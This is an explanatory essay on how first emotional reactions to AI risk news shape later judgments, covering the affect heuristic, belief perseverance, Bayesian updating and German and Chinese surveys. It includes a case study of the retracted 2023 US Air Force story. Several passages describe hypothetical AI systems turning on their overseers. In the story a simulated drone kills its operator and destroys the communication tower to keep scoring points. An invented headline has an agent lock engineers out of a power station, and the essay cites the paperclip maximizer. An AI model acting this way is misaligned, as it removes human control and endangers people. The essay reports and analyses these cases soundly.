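# How first emotional reactions to AI risk news shape later judgments by the public and experts

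## What a first reaction is and what it means for it to persist

People often feel alarm or relief at a news story about artificial intelligence (AI) before they know much about it. Psychologists have studied how early impressions of this kind affect later judgment since the 1970s, but mostly on topics unrelated to AI, such as what makes a good firefighter or what started a warehouse fire. With AI, one question is whether the early feeling still affects a person's estimate of the danger after better information arrives. Another is whether the person is wrong to let it. People can easily confuse the two questions and assume that any lasting effect is a mistake.

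Suppose an ordinary reader sees an (invented) headline on her phone on Monday, "AI agent locks engineers out of power station". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. She feels a jolt of alarm, thinks these systems must be more dangerous than she had believed, and puts the phone away. On Tuesday she learns more about the incident.

A first reaction to AI risk news is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, together with the rough judgment a person forms alongside it. Psychologists call the feeling affect, and it comes before reasoning or without it. A first reaction can also be reassuring, as it could be for someone who reads a headline mocking the fears of AI researchers.

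The fuller information she gets on Tuesday can take four forms. The newspaper may withdraw the story because a hoaxer fooled the reporter. It may add context, explaining that the lockout happened in a simulated power station that researchers had built to see what the agent would do. Someone may offer a counter-argument, as when an engineer explains that real stations have a manual override that software cannot access. Or there may be further news, such as a similar lockout in another country or a statement from a politician or scientist she trusts (political scientists call this an elite cue).

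### Five ideas that people run together

The affect heuristic and framing both concern how a first reaction forms. People who use the affect heuristic judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. In *Affect, risk, and decision making* (2005), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues place it under "risk as feelings", people's fast and instinctive reactions to danger, as opposed to "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific deliberation. Framing means presenting the same matter with a different emphasis or wording, which can change people's judgment of it. For example, if one researcher in ten expects a catastrophe, an editor can lead with that figure or with the nine in ten who do not expect one.

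Anchoring, in the strict sense, is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring can happen without emotion, as it did here, so a headline with a figure in it ("20% chance of disaster") could influence the estimate of a reader who felt nothing. Writers also use the word loosely for the pull of any first judgment on later ones, but the wheel experiment is not evidence for that broader claim.

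Belief perseverance and the continued influence effect are the two ideas that deal with fuller information, but their classic forms cover only cases where earlier information is withdrawn. Belief perseverance means holding on to a belief after the evidence that produced it turns out to be false. To study it, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave subjects invented case histories of firefighters and later told them the cases were fictitious. The continued influence effect means still using a corrected claim in one's reasoning, even while remembering the correction. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, give the example of a news report in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish. Readers first learn that a company dumped chemicals in the water and then that no evidence incriminates the company,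 but many still think the company should take responsibility.

*Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) distinguishes belief perseverance from the continued influence effect by what researchers measure. In the traditional perseverance experiment, people give their opinion on a general issue, and researchers check whether that opinion returns to where it was before the retracted claim. In the traditional continued-influence experiment, people explain a particular event, and researchers check whether the retracted claim appears in the explanation. A person could show either effect without the other. For example, someone who read a retracted story about an AI locking engineers out might think AI agents no more dangerous than she did before reading it, but still wonder about that AI when a friend mentions a power cut.

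A related concept, affective perseverance, means still having a feeling after learning that the information that caused it was false. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it fits what one already thinks, feels or wants, and it is one of several possible reasons a first reaction persists.

### How far a reasonable reader should move

To judge whether a first reaction persists too much, we need to know how much it should persist. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far evidence should shift a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The new odds that the danger is real are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

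Suppose that on Sunday the reader thought an AI danger was 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. In her view, a report like Monday's is four times as likely to appear if the danger is real. Her odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31%. This large increase is reasonable. Whether she should change her estimate again on Tuesday depends on what she learns that day.

| What she knows by Tuesday | How many times likelier all the evidence is if the danger is real | Reasonable estimate |
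|---|---|---|
| The report stands | 4 | about 31% |
| The newspaper has withdrawn the report completely | 1 | 10% |
| Context has weakened the report | 2 | about 18% |
| A counter-argument outweighs the report | ½ | about 5% |
| A second, independent report of equal strength has appeared | 16 | 64% |

Suppose a reader's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 31% after a news story. If the story is completely withdrawn and her estimate falls only to 20%, she has kept about half of the rise. If added context only weakens the story, her estimate should settle at about 18%. Remaining more worried than she was before the story is therefore not an error, though staying at 31% or returning to 10% would be.

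People depart from the rule in more than one way. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn problem in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. Someone who draws four red balls and one white should give odds of 8 to 1 that red is the more common colour, and someone who draws twelve red and eight white should give 16 to 1. Most people think the smaller sample is stronger evidence, and their odds are generally much less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency researchers named "conservatism". This affects how persistence is measured. A conservative reader might have gone up only to 20% on Monday. If she is still at 20% after the withdrawal, she has kept her whole rise, but a researcher who assumed she had reached 31% would wrongly conclude that she had lost half of it.

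Another of their results is more directly relevant to withdrawals, though only by analogy. People who knew that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers gave a 70% chance that an unknown member was an engineer. When they also read a short description of the man that was useless for telling the two professions apart, they said 50%, and so did people who knew that the group had only 30 engineers. A withdrawn report is also worthless evidence of a kind, so people who have read one could plausibly judge differently from people who never saw it, even if they have no stake in the matter and no strong feeling about it.

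### Why persistence by itself proves no bias

The 10% in the table assumes that the withdrawal is certainly correct, but real readers can seldom be sure of that. The newspaper might have withdrawn the report under pressure from a company's lawyers, for example. If a reader still thinks there is a one in four chance that the report was sound, her estimate should be a quarter of the way from 10% to 31%, or about 15%. An estimate of 20% would be justified only if she thought the withdrawal was about as likely to be wrong as right. The same 20% could therefore reflect a failure to update in one reader and reasonable distrust of the withdrawal in another.

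Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) formalized this idea in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*. They argue that earlier researchers usually treated continued influence as irrational because they assumed that new information should always replace old and that the retraction is known to be true. They instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which includes each source's reliability and the fact that whoever issues the retraction already knows about the original report. They asked 101 people to read short news reports, such as one in which a police officer blames a driver for an accident, and to estimate how reliable the sources were and how likely they were to make mistakes. When they entered these estimates into the network, belief in the original claim did not fall back to its starting level after the retraction. Much of the retraction's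 effect was to lower trust in the sources instead. They conclude that the continued influence effect would be irrational only if the two sources were entirely independent.

This is a good reason not to conclude too quickly that people are biased, but it does not show that the participants reasoned well. When asked directly how likely the original claim was, they tended to lower their estimates more than the network did, so by this standard they over-corrected. When the same researchers studied individuals in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), they found that many people accepted the assumptions that make persistence rational, but very few could do the calculation that follows from them, so a person can end up near a defensible estimate without having reasoned soundly.

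There is better evidence that people consider relevant factors, such as a source's credibility. In the waterworks experiment, Hey and colleagues told some of their 435 participants in advance whether each statement came from a credible journalist or a doubtful blogger. The original claim had a stronger effect when its source was credible, and the retraction reduced that effect more when its own source was credible. A reasonable reader would respond in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same degree.

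### When a feeling is evidence

The reader's alarm may distort her estimate, but it may also be informative. Psychologists distinguish feelings that the thing itself provokes (integral affect) from feelings that happen to be present for other reasons (incidental affect), as when bad weather sours someone's view of a proposal. If the power-station story frightens her because it describes people losing control of something they depend on, she is responding to a relevant feature of the case, but her fright is no guide to AI if it comes from sleeping badly or from the picture of an explosion that the editor ran beside the story.

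The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues for taking such feelings seriously. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, she grants that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk, but argues that it is a legitimate and perhaps unavoidable guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. In her Psyche essay, *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, she gives the example of power plants. To decide whether a plant is acceptable, people must consider who gets the benefits and who bears the danger, and emotion can draw attention to such points when a quantitative analysis leaves them out.

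The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more wary of moral intuitions. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (2010), he argues that much everyday morality consists of simple, intuitive rules that usually work well because people formed them on problems they suit. The rules go wrong when people apply them elsewhere as if they were universal. AI is a new setting for nearly everyone, so the quick moral reactions that AI news provokes may be unreliable. That is not a reason to discard them all, and Sunstein does not claim it is.

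When a first reaction persists, it matters which judgment has persisted. If the reader returns to exactly 10% after the withdrawal but remains angry that companies may connect AI agents to power stations without asking the people who live nearby, her anger is consistent with Bayes' rule. A 10% danger can be unacceptable, and the story may only have drawn her attention to it. If she is angry at one particular company for a lockout that never happened, her anger no longer has a basis and should end. Questionnaires that ask only "how concerned are you about AI?" can't separate these judgments, because a high answer could reflect an inflated probability or a settled moral view.

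### The test that would settle it

A researcher who wanted to know whether first reactions to AI news outlast their justification would have to do roughly this with a large number of people:

1. Ask everyone, before any news, how likely they think the danger is, how they feel about it and how acceptable they find it.
2. Show them a story under a headline, alarming for some and calm for others, with chance deciding who gets which. Ask again.
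3. Give everyone the same fuller information, and ask again at once.
4. Ask a last time some weeks later.

The experiment would also need two control groups, one that sees no story and another that sees the story but never the fuller information. The first would help the researcher separate the effects of the experiment from those of changes in the real news. The second would show how much the reaction fades without the fuller information.

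The comparison that counts is between the people who saw the alarming headline and the people who saw the calm one. By the end both groups know the same facts, so the gap that remains between them comes from the first reaction, and nobody has to settle what the right probability is. (An alarming wording may carry a little information of its own, about how seriously an editor took the story. Showing everyone both headlines at the end would deal with that.)

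Siebert and Siebert explain that the opening measurement is needed to tell whether a correction brings people back to where they began. Many experiments compare people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the false claim, which shows that correction helps but not whether it returns anyone to their starting point. Siebert and Siebert also change the wording of their questions at every round, because people who see the same question twice may repeat their old answer to seem consistent, which would look just like persistence.

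The delay matters because persuasion fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people between five and ten months after a conversation meant to change their attitudes on an issue, and all the effects had decayed substantially. An alarming headline, which takes seconds to read, may well fade faster than a conversation, although a story that people keep talking about might not fade at all.

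No published study appears to have done all of this with AI news, though separate studies have done most of it. Siebert and Siebert measured opinions before a false article, after it, after its retraction and after a further attempt to undo its influence, but the article was about remote work and half of the participants finished within about 19 minutes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, showed real news items about AI to 350 Americans in April 2023 and measured their concern before and after. The study had no control group and gave participants no fuller information, and the group itself recommends studies that follow people over time. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered the same questions before and after a talk about existential risk from AI, meaning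 the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. A talk comes closer to fuller information than a headline does, but the study did not measure how the audience felt when they first heard of the subject, and it did not follow them beyond that day.

*The next media fueled moral technology panic* covers the longest period of these studies. It links several rounds of a survey, begun soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, to the content of news about the chatbot. Such surveys can follow people's opinions over months of real coverage, but people choose what they read, and someone already worried about AI may seek out alarming stories.

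## How feelings shape judgments of risk and benefit

Dangerous technologies are often useful. People accept the dangers of cars, surgery and electricity because of their benefits, and a technology that was both dangerous and useless would probably not last long. We might therefore expect riskier technologies to have greater benefits, or at least expect risk and benefit to be unrelated.

The riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of many technologies and activities. According to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021), the raters thought motorcycles and nuclear power were very risky and had very little benefit, while antibiotics and vaccinations were very beneficial and fairly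 safe. This inverse relation puzzled researchers until 1994, when Alhakami and Slovic linked it to how a person felt about the technology. People who strongly liked or disliked something gave it risk and benefit ratings that were far apart, while people with neutral feelings gave it ratings that were closer together.

In *Affect, risk, and decision making*, Slovic and colleagues describe how a feeling could shape judgments of both risk and benefit. A person's mental images of a thing carry good or bad feelings of varying strength, which together form an "affect pool". Consulting this pool is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the question is complex. For example, someone who feels uneasy about nuclear power might consult that unease when asked how risky it is and answer "very", then consult the same unease when asked how beneficial it is and answer "not very".

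### Two experiments and a replication

Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested two consequences of this idea. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to analyse, the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit should get stronger under time pressure, and in the first study it did. This fits the theory, but people in a hurry might also rely on an overall opinion they reached by careful reasoning years ago, and the effect of time pressure alone doesn't show which they used.

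The second study came closer to showing cause and effect. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text, and rated them again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, and presented it as either high or low. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. If people derive both ratings from one feeling, a text about risk should also change their rating of benefit, and vice versa.

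Finucane et al. found that text about a technology's risks or benefits also tended to move people's rating of the other in the opposite direction. This result is usually summarized as a correlation of −0.74. (Correlations run from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they always rise together.) For each of twelve combinations of three technologies and four kinds of text, the researchers calculated how consistently participants changed the rating that the text was about and how consistently they changed the other one. They then correlated the twelve pairs. With only twelve points, the correlation has a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30). It also measures how regularly the two ratings move in opposite directions, so it could be strong even if the second rating hardly moved.

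Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with the original texts, after registering their plans in advance. They analysed the answers of 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. The same calculation gave −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British. They also worked out how far people moved the rating that the text did not address, on a ten-point scale:

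| What the text was about | Other rating | Change that the affect heuristic predicts | Change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The rating that the text was about differed by about 2.6 points between people who read a "high" text and people who read a "low" one. The other rating differed by about 1.2 points, a little under half as much, which is a large difference given that participants had learned nothing about that question.

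The fourth prediction failed. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings considerably, but they did not then think it riskier. The original data seem to show the same pattern. Efendic and colleagues suggest that missing benefits may not arouse much feeling, whereas dangers do. Or perhaps people know that technologies with little benefit are seldom very dangerous.

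Part of the spillover may not depend on feelings. Participants answered the question "how beneficial do you consider the use of nuclear power?", and a reasonable person could take that to mean the benefit minus the harm. That person would be right to lower her benefit rating after learning of a new danger. This reading can't easily explain why praise of a technology's benefits made people think it safer, so the 0.62 drop in perceived risk is better evidence for the affect heuristic than the larger 1.01 drop in perceived benefit.

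Even so, neither team showed that feelings produce the effect, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge about both their own study and the original. People may instead associate "risky" with "bad" and "beneficial" with "good", for instance, and answer accordingly. The replication measured the American participants' general mood, not their feelings about the technologies. The inverse relation was slightly stronger among people in a pleasant mood, whereas earlier experimenters had found that a bad mood strengthened it. Too few of the replication's participants were in a bad mood to resolve this conflict.

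### Strong in averages, weaker in individuals

Some of the correlations that researchers quote for the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit are very high. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether the relation appears only because one person answers both questions and wants the answers to match. They had 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 rate 64 activities. Some people rated only the risks, some only the benefits, and some both. Across the 64 activities, the average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people gave them, so a wish for consistency within one questionnaire can't explain the relation.

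However, the choice of activities may explain much of the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit. The list ran from taking ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. Students who rated the same list in a second study gave ecstasy 6.28 out of 7 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, and gave reading 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit. These ratings are sensible, so people could reach them without an affect heuristic. The correlation was only −0.35 among the recreational activities, few of which are very dangerous or very valuable.

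The relation is also weaker for individuals than for averages. Skagerlund and colleagues looked at each person's own 64 pairs of ratings and found an average correlation of −0.50, with large differences between people. The relation is weaker still when researchers test whether people who think a particular activity is riskier also think it is less beneficial. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016), in *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, report that the average correlation of this kind in the work of Finucane et al. was −0.12, with values between 0.07 and −0.44. In their own survey of British internet users about the legal risk of unlawful downloading, they found correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. Correlations of that size mean that perceived benefit accounts for 2 to 4% of the differences in how risky people think the activity is.

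The −0.85 has little bearing on whether an individual reader of AI news who is more alarmed than her neighbour will, as a result, think AI is less useful than her neighbour does.

### Whether reflection weakens it

If the inverse relation comes from quick feelings, people who tend to stop and think should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 students a set of mental tests, including the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Students who solved more of the puzzles showed a weaker inverse relation in their own ratings. After the researchers allowed for general intelligence, this result only just passed the usual statistical threshold. With 41 students and eight abilities tested, it could easily be luck, and Skagerlund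 and colleagues advise caution.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist got the opposite result with a far larger sample of 3,228 Swedes. They asked about gene technology for plants, gene technology for stem cells, pesticides, food additives and vaccines, and measured "need for cognition", or how much people say they enjoy thinking hard. They expected people who scored high on this scale to show a weaker inverse relation between perceived harm and benefit. But among the 635 highest scorers, ratings of harm and benefit to humans correlated at between −0.39 and −0.60, depending on the technology. Among the 500 lowest scorers, the correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44.

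Sleboda and Lagerkvist connect this with motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan and colleagues had found that people who are good with numbers disagree more sharply about climate change and nuclear power, perhaps because they are better at defending what they already think. On this account, reflective people can use their reasoning to make their judgments of risk and benefit fit an attitude they already hold.

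Careless answering may explain the positive correlation among the low scorers. The need-for-cognition scale has 30 statements, 12 in favour of hard thinking and 18 against it, and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers reverse the ratings for the 18 before adding up the scores. A bored respondent who marked "4" throughout would score 12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84, which is in the low group (below about 87.5). If she also marked high numbers for every question about harm and benefit, she would help to produce a positive correlation without holding any view about pesticides. The low group's averages look a little like this, at close to 7 on an 11-point scale for both harm and benefit, for pesticides and vaccines alike. The high group gave vaccines 8.69 for benefit and 4.35 for harm.

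Careless answering could explain the positive correlations among the low scorers, but the high scorers still showed a strong inverse relation, which makes it harder to argue that reflection removes the effect. The time-pressure experiment doesn't resolve this, because it limited people's chance to think rather than comparing people who like thinking with people who don't. Efendic and colleagues also did not repeat that experiment. So it is still unclear whether more reflective readers are less prone to the effect.

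### What people say about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the broadest evidence on AI. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or become within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. They recruited 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether they were positive or negative overall (their "value").

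Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.52. Across each person's average ratings, it was −0.64, so people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see it as less useful. Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in the scenarios' average value, while likelihood made no clear difference. The 96% may be so high partly because respondents took the questions about benefit (useless or useful) and value (negative or positive) to be nearly the same. The averages of the two had a correlation of 0.90.

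*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares these 1,100 people with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Average ratings in the table are on a scale from −100 to 100. The weights show how much a person's overall value rating changes with each one-point increase in risk or benefit when the other stays the same.

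| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 13 | 25 |
| Average risk | 35 | 19 |
| Average benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Average overall value | −20 | −4 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit, across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Perceived benefit affected overall judgments more than perceived risk did in both groups, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for the experts. The groups differed mainly in how strongly risk lowered their overall judgments, with an effect nearly twice as large for the public. The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was also much weaker among the experts, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only 119 experts.

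Experts may have learned to judge risk and benefit separately, but the result could also reflect who was in the sample. These experts chose to work on AI, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and recent papers. Sleboda and Lagerkvist note that studies of experts on other technologies have given conflicting results.

The public and the experts differed most over the worst scenarios. Both thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but the experts thought it much less likely (−76) than the public did (−20). The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI (18), while the experts leaned against it (−24). The experts in the paper, published in August 2025, were mostly European academics, half of whom had five years' experience or less. These ratings don't measure the actual risk.

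Some of the public's answers seem odd as considered judgments. People rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk (42) than AI supervising their private lives (67), perhaps because they thought it less likely. They also rated it only moderately useless (−29), while experts rated it −76. Many respondents were probably giving a rough impression of AI in general rather than examining each scenario. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of brief scenarios capture feelings more than careful weighing. The survey is therefore a reasonable record of first reactions, but a poor guide to what people would think after an hour with the subject.

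### When people see both risk and benefit

Even in the German data, people did not always treat risk and benefit as opposites. The public rated self-driving cars as fairly risky (36) and fairly useful (22), and the experts rated an AI that can optimize itself as risky (30) and very useful (58).

Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, also found this mixture in China. Their data come from face-to-face interviews in people's homes across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. On average, people agreed that AI brings benefits such as convenience and efficiency (4.97 out of 7) and risks such as job losses and invasions of privacy (4.50). The researchers asked how acceptable people found eleven uses of AI, from household robots to virtual companions. People who saw more risk were slightly *more* accepting (a correlation of 0.11), but perceived benefit correlated much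 more strongly with acceptance (0.49).

Ding and colleagues call this attitude "vigilant trust", meaning openness to AI combined with continued attention to what could go wrong. They cite several other studies in which people rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. In their own data, people who said they knew more about AI saw more benefits and also more risks. Familiarity may therefore give people a fuller picture of AI without making them more favorable toward it.

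The survey has three limitations. The average for the whole sample does not show how many people rated both risks and benefits highly. The researchers excluded people who answered "do not know" to key questions, which cut the sample from 10,294 to 6,617, so the results describe only those who felt able to judge. Respondents expressed their views of both risks and benefits by agreeing with statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would appear to see high risks and high benefits.

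The contrast with Germany may come as much from differences in the survey questions as from differences between the countries. Ding and colleagues asked about benefits and risks in different areas, so someone could consistently say that AI saves her time and threatens her privacy. Brauner and colleagues asked about the risk and usefulness of one scenario at a time, which encourages a single overall judgment. The same person could therefore seem ambivalent in Ding's survey and one-sided in Brauner's.

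In the simplest version of the affect heuristic, people judge both risk and benefit from a single good or bad feeling. This version has difficulty explaining people who rate AI high on both. Defenders could reply that people have mixed feelings, or that a feeling influences the two ratings without determining them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any pair of ratings would then fit it.

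### Whether the feeling comes first

A correlation between rating AI as risky and rating it as useless doesn't show how people reached those judgments. A German respondent who gives both ratings may have felt uneasy when she first read about AI, and that feeling may have shaped both. She may instead be a translator who lost clients to a chatbot and reached both conclusions by careful reasoning. Or she may have decided first that she had no use for AI, and then saw no point in running any risk for it. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people bring the two ratings into line because mixed views are uncomfortable, in which case either rating could have come first.

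To show that the feeling comes first, researchers have to change the feeling while keeping the facts the same. A few have come close. Efendic and colleagues describe an experiment by Keller and others in which people looked at photographs of houses in flooded regions and then rated risks as higher. But a photograph also carries some information, since it may remind people what a flood does to a house.

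Efendic and colleagues also describe a study by Siegrist and Sütterlin that is closer to the experience of following the news. People's feelings about nuclear and solar power influenced how they interpreted new information about each, to the disadvantage of nuclear power. If feelings about AI work the same way, a reader whose first headline made her uneasy might interpret the same later report more negatively than a reader whose first headline was cheerful.

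None of these experiments followed people for long. In the replication of Finucane et al., participants read one kind of text and gave their new ratings in the same session, so the study can't show how long the spillover lasts or whether a later text with the opposite message would undo it. Connor and Siegrist surveyed people about the risks and benefits of biotechnology twice, two years apart, and Skagerlund and colleagues describe the ratings as moderately stable. But most of those people had presumably heard of biotechnology long before the first survey, so the stability could reflect a first reaction or everything they had learned since.

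## What is left when an alarming report is withdrawn

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's online summary of the talks, which Vice quoted at length, Hamilton described an AI drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missiles. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, but a human operator had the final say over each strike and sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders.

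The society's writers called this a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". Nobody claimed a real person had died.

Vice ran the story on the evening of Thursday 1 June, headlined "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". It drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to the British broadcaster Channel 4. Vice's editors then changed the article three times. At 8:37 p.m. they put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no human had died. At 12:55 a.m. they added a denial from the Air Force. At 7:30 a.m. on Friday they added a statement from the society, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulated test was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force would not need to "in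 order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

The Air Force explained the error differently. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said the colonel's remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Misspeaking and being quoted out of context are different mistakes, and neither fits easily with the colonel's statement "We were training it in simulation", so a suspicious reader had some reason to doubt the correction. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, could not verify which simulations the Air Force had or had not run, and concludes only that no evidence for the story remained once its source had backtracked.

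### Copies without the correction

Anyone who opened Vice's article after Friday morning saw the corrected version, but many people had seen the story elsewhere. Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, found the claim in an Instagram post of 2 June that was still up four days later. The post contained a screenshot of Vice's first headline, which the correction could not change. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) notes that other people posted the story after the correction. One wrote "Literally, Skynet", referring to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

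The fullest record of how news outlets handled the story comes from the Balkans. SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) reviews the region's coverage, most of which relied on a Guardian article. Dozens of outlets ran the story, some with headlines that left out the simulation ("AI killed its operator"). At least eleven included the Air Force's denial in their articles, and two more included it under headlines that still presented the killing as real. Others, such as Klix and N1 Hrvatska, published the correction in a new article and left the old one online uncorrected.

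Something similar happened in English-language coverage. PC Gamer put an update at the top and left the original story below it. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* is still online under that headline, and so is The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test*. A few weeks after the event, Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* said that people had largely ignored the correction, but it didn't count readers of either version. Later in 2023, Stratton and Kehrt opened an article for The War Horse, a military news site, by retelling the colonel's "unnerving scenario".

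No one appears to have surveyed readers' beliefs before the story, after it, and again after the correction. The uncorrected pages show only what people could still read.

### What Hamilton did not take back

A reader of the first headline could have formed at least three beliefs. The first, that a drone had killed someone, was a misreading. Hamilton withdrew the second, that the Air Force had watched a simulated drone attack its simulated operator. He repeated the third, that an AI which scores points for hitting targets might attack whoever stops it.

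The third belief is also much older than the talk. Vice compared the drone to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a powerful AI he imagined in 2003 that is told only to make paperclips and removes anyone who gets in its way.

A reader should give up whatever the supposed test added to her estimate of the danger, but she can keep what she learned from the argument about points if it was new to her and she found it sound. A colonel's opinion that something could happen is also some evidence, though much weaker than a test in which it did. Fact-checkers had trouble with the same distinction. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim "False", while Reuters chose "Missing context" because an Air Force official really had told the story.

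If someone had surveyed the readers of June 2023, their answers would have been hard to interpret for this reason. Psychologists avoid the problem by inventing the facts in their experiments, so they know exactly how much a withdrawal should change people's judgments.

### False scores and invented firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false scores. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, a third of the participants were told they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. The researchers then revealed that they had assigned the scores at random beforehand. The students understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability higher and expected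 to do better next time than those given low scores. Observers who also heard the explanation made the same error about the students.

Self-image is a special case because people care about it and have plenty of other memories that could support either verdict. The firefighter studies by Anderson and colleagues are closer to news because their subjects had no stake in the matter. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. In half of the booklets the successful man liked taking risks, and in the other half he was cautious. The researchers later asked the students what percentage of risky choices they would expect from successful and from failed firefighters, and subtracted the second figure from the first. A positive result means the student thinks risk-takers make better firefighters.

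The table shows the averages from the second experiment, with ten students in each group.

| What the students did | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Explained the pattern in writing, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Learned that the cases were invented, without writing an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

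Students who learned the truth without writing anything kept about half of the gap, and those who had first written an explanation kept two thirds. Both groups should have kept none of it. The difference between the groups could be due to chance on this measure alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined all three measures. Two invented cases are very weak evidence to begin with, and the students did not doubt the debriefing. They thought it irrelevant because the pattern seemed true to them by then. One student in a group that had read about successful risk-takers warned the researchers that nobody would believe the opposite.

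Anderson and colleagues think people keep the explanation they formed even after the evidence for it is discredited. If a student reasons that a good firefighter must dare to enter a burning building, that reasoning still seems sound after the student learns that the firefighter was invented. They accept that this is sometimes legitimate, because a bad example can draw attention to a real cause. But students who read opposite cases ended up with opposite beliefs, which can't both be right.

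Readers of the drone story did not have to work out why the drone attacked the operator, because the colonel explained the points. If Anderson and colleagues are right, the correction of 2 June should have done little to weaken the belief that such drones are dangerous, even among people who fully accepted that the test never took place.

These experiments ended within a single session. In one study with a delay, Lepper and colleagues gave students good or bad instruction on a task. The students drew conclusions about their own abilities from their results, even when they recognized how good or bad the teaching had been. The effect was still there weeks later, and it was generally larger among the students with the clearest reason to discount their results.

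### The warehouse fire, and how much usually remains

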